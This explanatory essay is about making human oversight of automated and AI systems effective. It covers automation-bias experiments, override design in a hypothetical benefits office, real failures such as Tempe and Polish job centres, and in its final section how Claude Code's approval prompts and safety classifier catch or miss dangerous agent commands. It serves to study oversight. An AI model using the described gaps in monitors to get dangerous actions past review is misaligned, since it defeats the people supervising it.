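*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial published in November, found no benefit from forcing. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to 60 percent on the next ten, 50 percent on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

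Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could listen again and revise their answer.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58 percent of the errors there. Those who judged first caught 52 percent, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65 percent. A simple comparison of these two averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the trial is weak evidence that making people judge first does harm, and it shows no sign that doing so helped.

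Among the participants who judged first, accuracy before seeing the recommendation stayed roughly stable across the four blocks, so they hadn't become worse at hearing murmurs. As the AI got worse, their final answers became less accurate than their first ones. Their confidence in their own answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5 percent said they had noticed.

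### Why forcing helped in one experiment and not the other

The errors in the meal experiment were easier to check. The AI had overlooked a high-carbohydrate ingredient that was visible in the photograph, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. A participant who had already picked out the potatoes could see that they weren't on the list. Disagreements about heart murmurs are harder to settle by looking or listening again, and participants rated their own listening skill as middling. A person who judges first can notice when she disagrees with the AI, but she also needs a way to find out who is right.

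The claim of 96 percent accuracy made this harder. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, believes the 96 percent figure, and assumes that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. When they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right six times out of seven, so it would be sensible to change her answer, even though the figure no longer applied to the system she was using. Feedback after each recording might have corrected this belief, but the participants got none.

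Also, only one of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment resembles the one in the heart-sound trial. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, but some people who had to click to see the suggestion may never have done so, and so couldn't have followed wrong advice. The heart-sound trial was much smaller, and its last block combined total failure with mismatched pictures, so we can't tell which affected people more.

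The most useful explanation for the benefits office seems to be that some errors were easier for people to check than others. Forcing should work better on a dispute about payday dates, which a payslip can settle, than on one about whether a claimant lives with a partner, where the file may contain only hints.

It also matters why an operator changes her mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw the AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they missed, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The office could ask a caseworker who revises her answer to name the document that changed her mind. This might make her look at the evidence again, but these studies didn't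 test it.

### Whether to show confidence

A confidence figure can help an operator decide whether to doubt the system's judgement or their own if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that their language model's raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so they corrected the scores before showing them to people.

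In one of their tasks, participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, with or without help from an AI. The AI misjudged eight of the 50 reviews, and seven of those were among the 25 on which it was less confident, so low confidence was a useful sign that it might be wrong. People who saw its recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people alone and 84 percent for the AI alone. But everyone who got a recommendation also saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show how much seeing the confidence contributed.

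Buçinca and colleagues told some participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and found no significant difference from showing the explanation alone. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. His experiment didn't test this.

Confidence scores are also least useful when the system gives a wrong answer a high score, as with the payroll fault that doubled honest claimants' wages. A caseworker who sees a score of 98 has less reason to open the payslips. The heart-sound trial suggests that an overall accuracy figure has the same weakness. If the office shows confidence scores at all, it should probably show them after the caseworker's first judgement and base them on recent results for similar claims.

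### Whether and how to explain

An explanation of a single output is supposed to let the operator spot bad reasoning. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* with 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor, fair or best choice, worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them, although the simulated system that made the recommendations would have scored 0.667 alone.

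Correct recommendations raised the average slightly, to 0.384, but the gain was not significant. Incorrect recommendations lowered it to 0.299, and the result varied with the explanation.

| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| With a statement that it used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| With four facts from the patient's history that contributed to it | 0.262 |
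| With relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Only the list of four facts led to a significantly lower score than no recommendation. The differences between types of explanation were not significant, so this doesn't show that the list was worse than no explanation. But the study provides no good evidence that any of the explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice. Of the explanations, the prescribing rules led to the highest score, perhaps because clinicians could apply them to the patient themselves, though this too may be chance.

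Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with 1,626 people judging beer and book reviews and answering law-school admission questions. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. For the law-school questions, a researcher wrote a logical argument for whichever answer the AI gave. Adding explanations to the AI's confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks, and people became more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Having a researcher write the arguments didn't solve this problem, because a person can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

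Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have made them warier of the AI.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

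The October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, because it linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But the researchers call this analysis exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they examined each feature of the experiments separately, so the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways that affected the gains.

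Even if explanations caused the larger gains, operators might not be catching more of the software's errors. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, a caseworker working alone is wrong on 250, and an explanation makes her more inclined to agree with the software. She could then make fewer mistakes overall without catching any more of the software's errors.

| | Catch rate | False reversal rate | Software errors missed | Right decisions spoiled | Total errors |
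|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 50% | 20% | 50 | 180 | 230 |
| With explanations | 20% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 125 |

With explanations, she makes 125 fewer errors than she would alone, compared with 20 fewer without them. But she catches only 20 of the software's mistakes, down from 50, and the software would have made 100 errors without her. Testing whether explanations help people catch errors requires separate results for right and wrong outputs, which Jacobs et al. and Bansal et al. report.

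Some kinds of explanation may still be worth showing. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output. A radiologist can look at a marked area of an image, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, they scored 76 percent on diagnosis with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez presents the idea about checking as a hypothesis, since the trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little.

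By that reasoning, "counted £620 paid on 2 October and £620 paid on 30 October" is a useful explanation because the caseworker can check it against the payslips, whereas "Earnings pattern: +31 points" gives her nothing to check. The points attributed to each factor are often approximations that another program calculates after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory results.

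### Two screens for the same claim

A claimant earns £620 every four weeks and declares £620 for October. Her employer paid her on 2 October, mostly for work in September, and again on 30 October. The software adds the two payments, flags her for hiding half her income, and recommends suspending her benefit. The first mock screen prompts the caseworker to agree with this recommendation.

```
CLAIM 20417                        FRAUD SCORE: 86
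Recommendation: SUSPEND            System accuracy: 95%

Main factors:  undeclared earnings   +31
               change of address      +9

[ APPROVE SUSPENSION ]             More options >
                                   Documents (3) >
```

The second screen starts with the evidence and asks for her view.

```
CLAIM 20417          Are the October wages correct?

The claimant declared £620. Payslips dated 2 October and 30 October each show £620, the first for work from 5 September to 2 October and the second for work from 3 October to 30 October. The payroll total for October is £1,240. The claimant's name, birth date and address match in the identity check. The claimant wrote, "I am paid every four weeks."

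[ Correct ]   [ Under-reported ]   [ Need more information ]
Document that decided it: ______________
```

Once she has answered, the software's output appears below her own.

```
Your view:      wages correct
Software:       suspend
It counted:     £620 (2 Oct) + £620 (30 Oct) = £1,240
It didn't use:  payslips, claimant's note
Similar flags:  14 in 100 were wrong

[ Continue payment ]   [ Suspend ]   [ Ask the claimant ]
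If you changed your view, which document changed it? ________
```

The evidence for these features is uneven.

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | Mixed: Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing reduced over-reliance, while Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit |
| Showing the chance of error | Weak: confidence can be informative, but its separate effect on catching errors is unclear |
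| Listing factors that support the recommendation | No good evidence that this protects against wrong advice; Bansal and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with wrong answers |
| Putting payslips beside payroll entries | Plausible but untested in these experiments |
| Listing what the software counted and didn't use | Plausible; the meal experiment included a similar list but didn't test it separately |
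| Asking which document decided the case | Plausible but untested in these experiments |
| Giving all the options equally prominent buttons | Plausible but untested in these experiments |

If caseworkers receive only claims that the software recommends suspending, they know its recommendation before they open the file, however the second screen is laid out. To hide the recommendation, the office would have to mix in claims that the software recommends paying. Caseworkers would then have more files to read, but they could no longer assume that every claimant in the queue was under suspicion.

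## Giving the operator authority, time and means to intervene

A caseworker who has read the payslips and concluded that the wages are correct still has to stop the suspension. Her judgement won't help the claimant if the "continue payment" button doesn't cancel the stop order, if her manager has told her not to press it, or if she has 60 more files to clear before lunch.

### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted these conditions in 2025 but changed the emphasis of the third.

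1. She has the means to intervene, so something she can do will change the result. A broken stop button, or an objection that nobody reads, is only a "pseudo-option".
2. She has access to the information she needs to recognise a problem and choose a remedy.
3. She is free to override the system. Sterz and colleagues call this self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing job may prevent. The EDPS calls it agency and emphasises fear of the employer's reaction.
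4. She has fitting intentions, so she wants to prevent harm to the people concerned.

Human oversight has failed for lack of each of these conditions. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Dutch officials reviewed and decided on the childcare-benefit applications with the highest risk scores, but according to *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, nobody told them why the model had produced those scores. Polish job counsellors could change a result on screen, but some of their managers forbade it. The EDPS gives Australia's Robodebt as its example of poor intentions, because targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they processed.

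In a benefits office, the conditions roughly multiply to give the catch rate, the share of wrongly suspended claims that a caseworker corrects before payday. Suppose that 80 percent of these claims have evidence of the error on file. When the evidence is there, the caseworker cares enough to look for it 90 percent of the time. When she finds it, she feels free to override 90 percent of the time, and 90 percent of her overrides take effect before payday. Her catch rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 58 percent. Putting the evidence in every file would raise it to 73 percent. But if she feels free to override only 10 percent of the time because her manager is hostile, her catch rate is about 6 percent, and complete files would raise it only to 8 percent. An office that buys a better screen without asking whether staff dare to act on what it shows may therefore gain very little.

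### What the operator can do

"Override" covers several actions, and a system that offers only "approve" and "reject" leaves out most of them.

| Action | What the software must do | What the office must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the suspension | Cancel the stop order and the letter, and confirm that the bank has the cancellation | Caseworkers who may refuse without asking permission |
| Amend it | Accept corrected wages and recalculate the benefit | Caseworkers who know the benefit rules |
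| Hold it for inquiry | Keep paying, and bring the file back on a set date | Time to phone claimants and employers |
| Escalate it | Pass on the file with her notes, and show her the answer | A specialist who answers before payday |
| Suspend the whole system | Stop new decisions without losing the claims in progress | Someone on duty with the authority to do it |
| Return to manual work | Let staff open and decide claims without a score | Enough people who can still do the work unaided |

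The default outcome matters most when a caseworker puts a case on hold. The payment should continue until somebody decides to stop it. Suppose she asks for a payslip on the 20th and the claimant posts it on the 27th. If the payment stops on the 28th because nobody has opened the envelope, she has only delayed a wrongful suspension.

Halting the whole system is a much bigger step, and the office should work out beforehand when it is worth taking. In an ordinary month, the software proposes 10,000 suspensions and 500 of them are wrong. Halting them all would prevent £400,000 of harm to claimants, at the office's figure of £800 per wrong suspension. It would also let through 9,500 fraudulent payments at £200 each, or £1.9 million. With these values, halting all the suspensions is better than letting them all go ahead only when more than one in five is wrong.

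A fault that affects one group can justify stopping that group's decisions much sooner than stopping the whole system. Suppose 150 of the month's proposed suspensions rely on the payroll company's records, including 100 caused by the fault that doubled honest claimants' wages. Two in three of those suspensions are wrong, so the supervisor should halt all 150 and leave the rest running. He can do this only if the software lets him stop decisions by data source. If he has a single switch for the whole system, he will probably hesitate to use it, and with good reason.

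### How many minutes each case gets

Reviewing the 2,000 least certain suspensions takes 500 hours a month at 15 minutes each. If each caseworker has 100 hours a month for reviews after leave, training and other duties, the office needs five caseworkers. If the number of suspensions to review doubles to 4,000 and the office hires nobody, caseworkers have seven and a half minutes for each one.

The effect on difficult cases is worse than the average suggests. Suppose one file in five needs a phone call or a missing document and takes 40 minutes. With 2,000 files, these inquiries take 267 hours, which leaves almost nine minutes for each of the other files. With 4,000 files, they would take 533 hours, more than the caseworkers have even if they did nothing else. The caseworkers would presumably stop making these inquiries, even though the "hold for inquiry" button would still be on the screen.

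Rushing through all the files may not catch any more errors than reviewing half of them properly. Suppose 15 percent of the 4,000 suspensions are wrong, and halving the review time from 15 minutes per file cuts the share of errors caught from 50 to 25 percent. The caseworkers would then correct 150 errors. They would also correct 150 if they spent the full 15 minutes on each of 2,000 randomly chosen files. If they wrongly reverse 3 percent of the correct suspensions they review at either pace, they would make 51 such mistakes instead of 102. The office would have to keep paying the other 2,000 claimants until someone reviewed their files, because otherwise their suspensions would be fully automated decisions. The catch rate may not fall in proportion to review time, so the office should time some reviews and check their accuracy before it sets a quota.

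How long a review takes depends on the judgement involved. In an example from the EDPS, a person can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI was likely to make, or to focus on borderline grades.

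The office also needs to know how much work it could do without the software. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 30 minutes, 10,000 claims take 5,000 hours. The five caseworkers have 500 hours between them, enough for 1,000 claims. A plan to return to manual work therefore has to specify which 1,000 claims come first and what happens to the other claimants. Otherwise, the office will be under great pressure to switch a faulty system back on.

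### Polish job counsellors who rarely said no

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with access to different kinds of help. It calculated a score from 24 items, eight from existing records and 16 that a counsellor entered during an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that about a third of people were assigned to the third group, which shut them out of most support, and that they could not appeal. The counsellor could change the group if she disagreed.

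According to early ministry figures, counsellors did so in 0.58 percent of cases. The share stayed below 4 percent, although nearly half of counsellors had used the option at least once.

Counsellors had several reasons to leave the result alone. They could accept it without a justification, but had to type one to change it, and the ministry could check what they wrote. A highlighted message also reminded them that the system recorded every change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each item the counsellor had to enter. If a justification took five minutes to write, changing one result would have roughly doubled the time spent on that person. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

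A low override rate can also mean that people agree with the software. But in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors were critical of the system but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it instead. According to the earlier paper, the software's list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a person without an address. Another workaround was to make sure that homeless people were put in the third group whatever their answers.

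So the official rate understates how much counsellors influenced the results. If overrides are made difficult, staff may change the inputs instead, and then nobody can see that a person intervened or check whether she was right. The homeless jobseeker would have had a better chance of challenging an override recorded openly with a written reason, if the law had allowed an appeal.

Poland's government decided to abolish the system after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified which data the system could use. The country's audit office had also found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

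Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report only when they override a result may let a bad one stand. On the benefits office's second screen, the caseworker names the document that decided the case whether or not she agrees with the software, so disagreeing takes no extra writing. If this takes a minute per file, 2,000 files take about 33 hours a month, or a third of one caseworker's reviewing time.

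### When the employer's interests come first

An operator with time and authority may still use them for something other than protecting the people affected by a decision. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, studied this in an experiment where 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received no recommendations, some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others received them from an AI without that safeguard.

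EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) found that participants were as likely to follow an unfair AI system as a fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own biases still affected what they decided. In separate interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests before fairness.

The experiment is better evidence about the information people had than about their intentions. A loan officer who sees one refusal can't easily tell that the system refuses too many women, because that pattern shows only across many applications. Even someone who wanted very much to be fair could have followed the biased system without realising it was biased. The interviews are better evidence about motives, though what people say in a workshop may differ from what they do at work.

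Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both appoint the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the software's ranking. These duties conflict if her only remedy is to interview people whom the software ranks lower. A benefits caseworker faces a similar conflict if her office judges her by the money she saves. The office could assign the checking of suspensions to someone who doesn't report to the manager with the savings target.

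Intentions can also weaken when people can't see what their work achieves. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing a learning assistant's conversations with students in a statistics course. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating and helped the tutors share it with one another, but they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the course used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study was small, and the setting was low-stakes.

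### A thousand targets in a day

In military targeting, the stakes are very high and there is great pressure to decide quickly. Maven is a military AI system from the American company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

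The cause of that strike has not been established. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

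A pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show that people merely approved what the software proposed. Several people can review targets at once. At 15 minutes a target, the reviews would take 250 hours, or about 11 people working at any given time. Officers may also have examined many of the targets before the war. To judge whether people merely approved the proposals, an investigator would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

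Amodei's statement leaves the same questions open. A human can make the final decision with only an old image of the building. If the intelligence was out of date, extra minutes would have helped only if the reviewer could get a newer picture or ask someone who knew the area. If officials did ignore warnings, somebody had the right information but couldn't stop the strike, and the military needed a way for that person to put the target on hold.

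### Who takes the blame

When a decision goes wrong, people usually focus on the last person who handled it. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called an operator who is blamed for what she couldn't control a "liability sponge". Elish also uses the term "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, which the EDPS cites, the operator protects the technology by taking the blame, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

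People may accept such blame too readily. In the online experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI let them choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with one action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

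The researchers suggest that designers can remove bad options without weakening an operator's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. However, participants who had a choice felt more responsible for the final crash than those who had none, although no choice could have saved the drone. Their ratings may also reflect the nine earlier rounds, where their choices did matter. Still, an office shouldn't take a caseworker's feeling of responsibility as a sign that she has real power.

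Sterz and colleagues offer a better test, by which a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she had the power to affect it, knew enough about the situation and was in control of her own actions. Several people can meet this test for the same outcome. Its three conditions are also the first three conditions for effective oversight, so an office that deprives its caseworkers of any one of these conditions also loses its grounds for blaming the caseworkers.

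| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The caseworker had 15 minutes, saw the payslip and approved the suspension anyway | The caseworker |
| She had 90 seconds for each file | The manager who set the quota |
| Her manager had told her not to override | That manager |
| She released the payment, but the command never reached the bank | The supplier, and the official who accepted the software without testing that command |
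| The payroll feed doubled the wages and the file contained no payslip | The payroll company, and the team that checks incoming data |
| The threshold of 80 caught too many honest people | The managers who chose it |

Dividing responsibility this way could let everyone blame someone else. The office can reduce that risk by naming the people in the right-hand column before the system goes live, along with one senior official who has the power to suspend it and answers for the whole arrangement. Green (2022) would go further, because he thinks policies requiring human oversight let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. He proposes requiring an agency to first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could then adopt the system only after democratic review and approval.

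Green's proposal puts the burden on the people who can still decide against buying the software, but conditions may change after approval. An agency might win approval by showing that caseworkers catch half of the errors when they have 15 minutes for each file. If two of its five caseworkers then left and a hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing them, the remaining three would have nine minutes for each file.

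The caseworkers can't hire anyone, but they will be the first to notice when there is too little time for review. The office could give them a button marked "not enough time to judge", which keeps the claimant's payment running and sends the file to the manager responsible for staffing. If the manager receives 300 of these files a month, and each needs 15 minutes, the manager knows that the office is short of 75 hours of review and can hire someone or answer for not doing so.

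## Supervising systems that act continuously or in many steps

A caseworker reviewing a proposed suspension of a payment can take as long as she needs, provided the payment continues until she decides. But someone supervising a moving car or a running program has to notice a problem, understand it and act before the problem causes harm, because the system keeps acting while she thinks.

### The time budget

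Supervision can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the action to work < time until harm

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, about 45 miles an hour, and its operator needs five seconds to notice a problem, identify it and press the brake. The car covers 100 metres in that time. Firm braking takes nearly three more seconds and another 29 metres, so she can stop in time only if the obstacle is at least 129 metres away. If it is 80 metres away, the car hits it at full speed a second before she presses the brake. A driver who was already steering, and needed only a second and a half to press the brake, would have stopped with 21 metres to spare.

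Noticing a problem quickly isn't enough if the operator can't understand it. The Lion Air captain, for example, kept bringing the 737 MAX's nose back up without knowing what was pushing it down.

The benefits office has days instead of seconds to intervene, but it can still run out of time. Suppose the software prepares the week's payment stops on Monday, the bank accepts cancellations until noon on Thursday, and payday is Friday. The supervisor could halt the run in ten minutes. But if he sees only the number of stops, and it looks normal, he won't learn about a payroll fault until claimants start phoning on Friday.

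### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervisors of automatic systems are often badly placed to step in. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft.

1. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate.
2. The operator's remaining work is mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something on which little happens, and can't keep it up for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.
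3. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching may no longer be an expert.
4. She also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who control it by hand learn this as they work, while a supervisor may have to piece it together after the alarm sounds.
5. The system usually needs help when conditions are abnormal, so she has to perform unusually well with less practice than before.
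6. The more reliable the system is, the less practice she gets. The most successful automatic systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge also warned that the first supervisors of an automated process rely on skills they gained by running it manually. Their successors never get the chance to learn those skills. An office's supervision of an automated system might work well for ten years and then fail as the older caseworkers retire.

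Her paper makes a strong case that these problems exist, but it doesn't establish how fast skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, is an attempt to measure this. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the live video. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

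The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

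Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something and begun to search less actively. That would still harm patients, but a change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study is decent evidence that unaided performance can drop soon after doctors start using AI, and weaker evidence of the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

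### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at close to 20 metres a second when it detected her.

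| Time before impact | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 110 metres | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | 100 to 30 metres | It kept changing the classification and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | 23 metres | It recognised the danger, then held back for one second, a delay meant to prevent braking for false alarms |
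| 0.2 seconds | 4 metres | It sounded an alarm and began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | Less than half a metre | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm four metres before impact. Uber's design therefore depended on the operator noticing the danger herself, but she was looking down until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. If she had seen Herzberg when the sensors detected her, responding in a second and a half would have left ample room to stop, but after five seconds she would have braked only about 12 metres away, too late to stop.

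The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her mobile phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars some months earlier, and seldom checked whether the remaining one was paying attention. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

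Her inattention was a serious failure, and Uber had good reason to expect it. The company had given her a task that people were known to do badly and then supervised her poorly.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Driverless taxi services no longer rely on a person taking over within seconds. Waymo, an American company owned by Alphabet, described its approach, which it calls fleet response, in a 2024 post. Remote staff can answer a car's queries about a confusing scene or suggest a path, while the car does the driving. This gives staff much more time to respond, provided that the car detects that it needs help and can wait safely for an answer.

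Waymo's cars have a good safety record on city streets. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes involving injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes an adjustment for crashes that people don't report to the police, which is reasonable but adds uncertainty.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. The study covered about 50 million miles across four markets from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, one of the four markets, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

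Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where a problem led the company to recall its software in June 2026. Its cars could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, the software could fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and made more remote assistance possible for cars that entered such a zone, according to a later NHTSA filing, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

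The fix wasn't enough, and on 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes repeated entries into active work zones and a video of a car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

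Remote advice is of limited use in these cases, because a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't request it. Even if the car did, at 30 metres a second it would travel 150 metres while a remote worker took five seconds to respond, and further if the connection was delayed. The car also can't safely stop and wait, since a stationary car in a freeway lane is itself a danger. The results on city streets are still strong despite these limits, but they don't justify using the same arrangement on every road.

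### Which of an agent's actions to approve

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of actions. Suppose a manager at the benefits office tells an agent to correct the records of the 100 claimants whose wages the payroll company doubled. The agent might take 300 actions as it searches the database, writes a program, changes entries and emails employers. If the manager spent ten seconds approving each action, it would take her 50 minutes.

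Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval of each action by default. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since most commands are harmless, that rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

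An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The participants refused only six of the commands it let through. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the product. The participants had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The experiment used only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, agrees that constant requests make people click without thinking. But he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

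Since August 2026, the classifier has checked actions by default on most Claude Code plans for individuals and teams. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at outside systems. The agent then tries another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row it returns to requesting approval. This leaves people far fewer decisions, so they can spend longer on each. But nobody reviews a dangerous action that the classifier labels safe, which is also the weakness of sending caseworkers only the least certain files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

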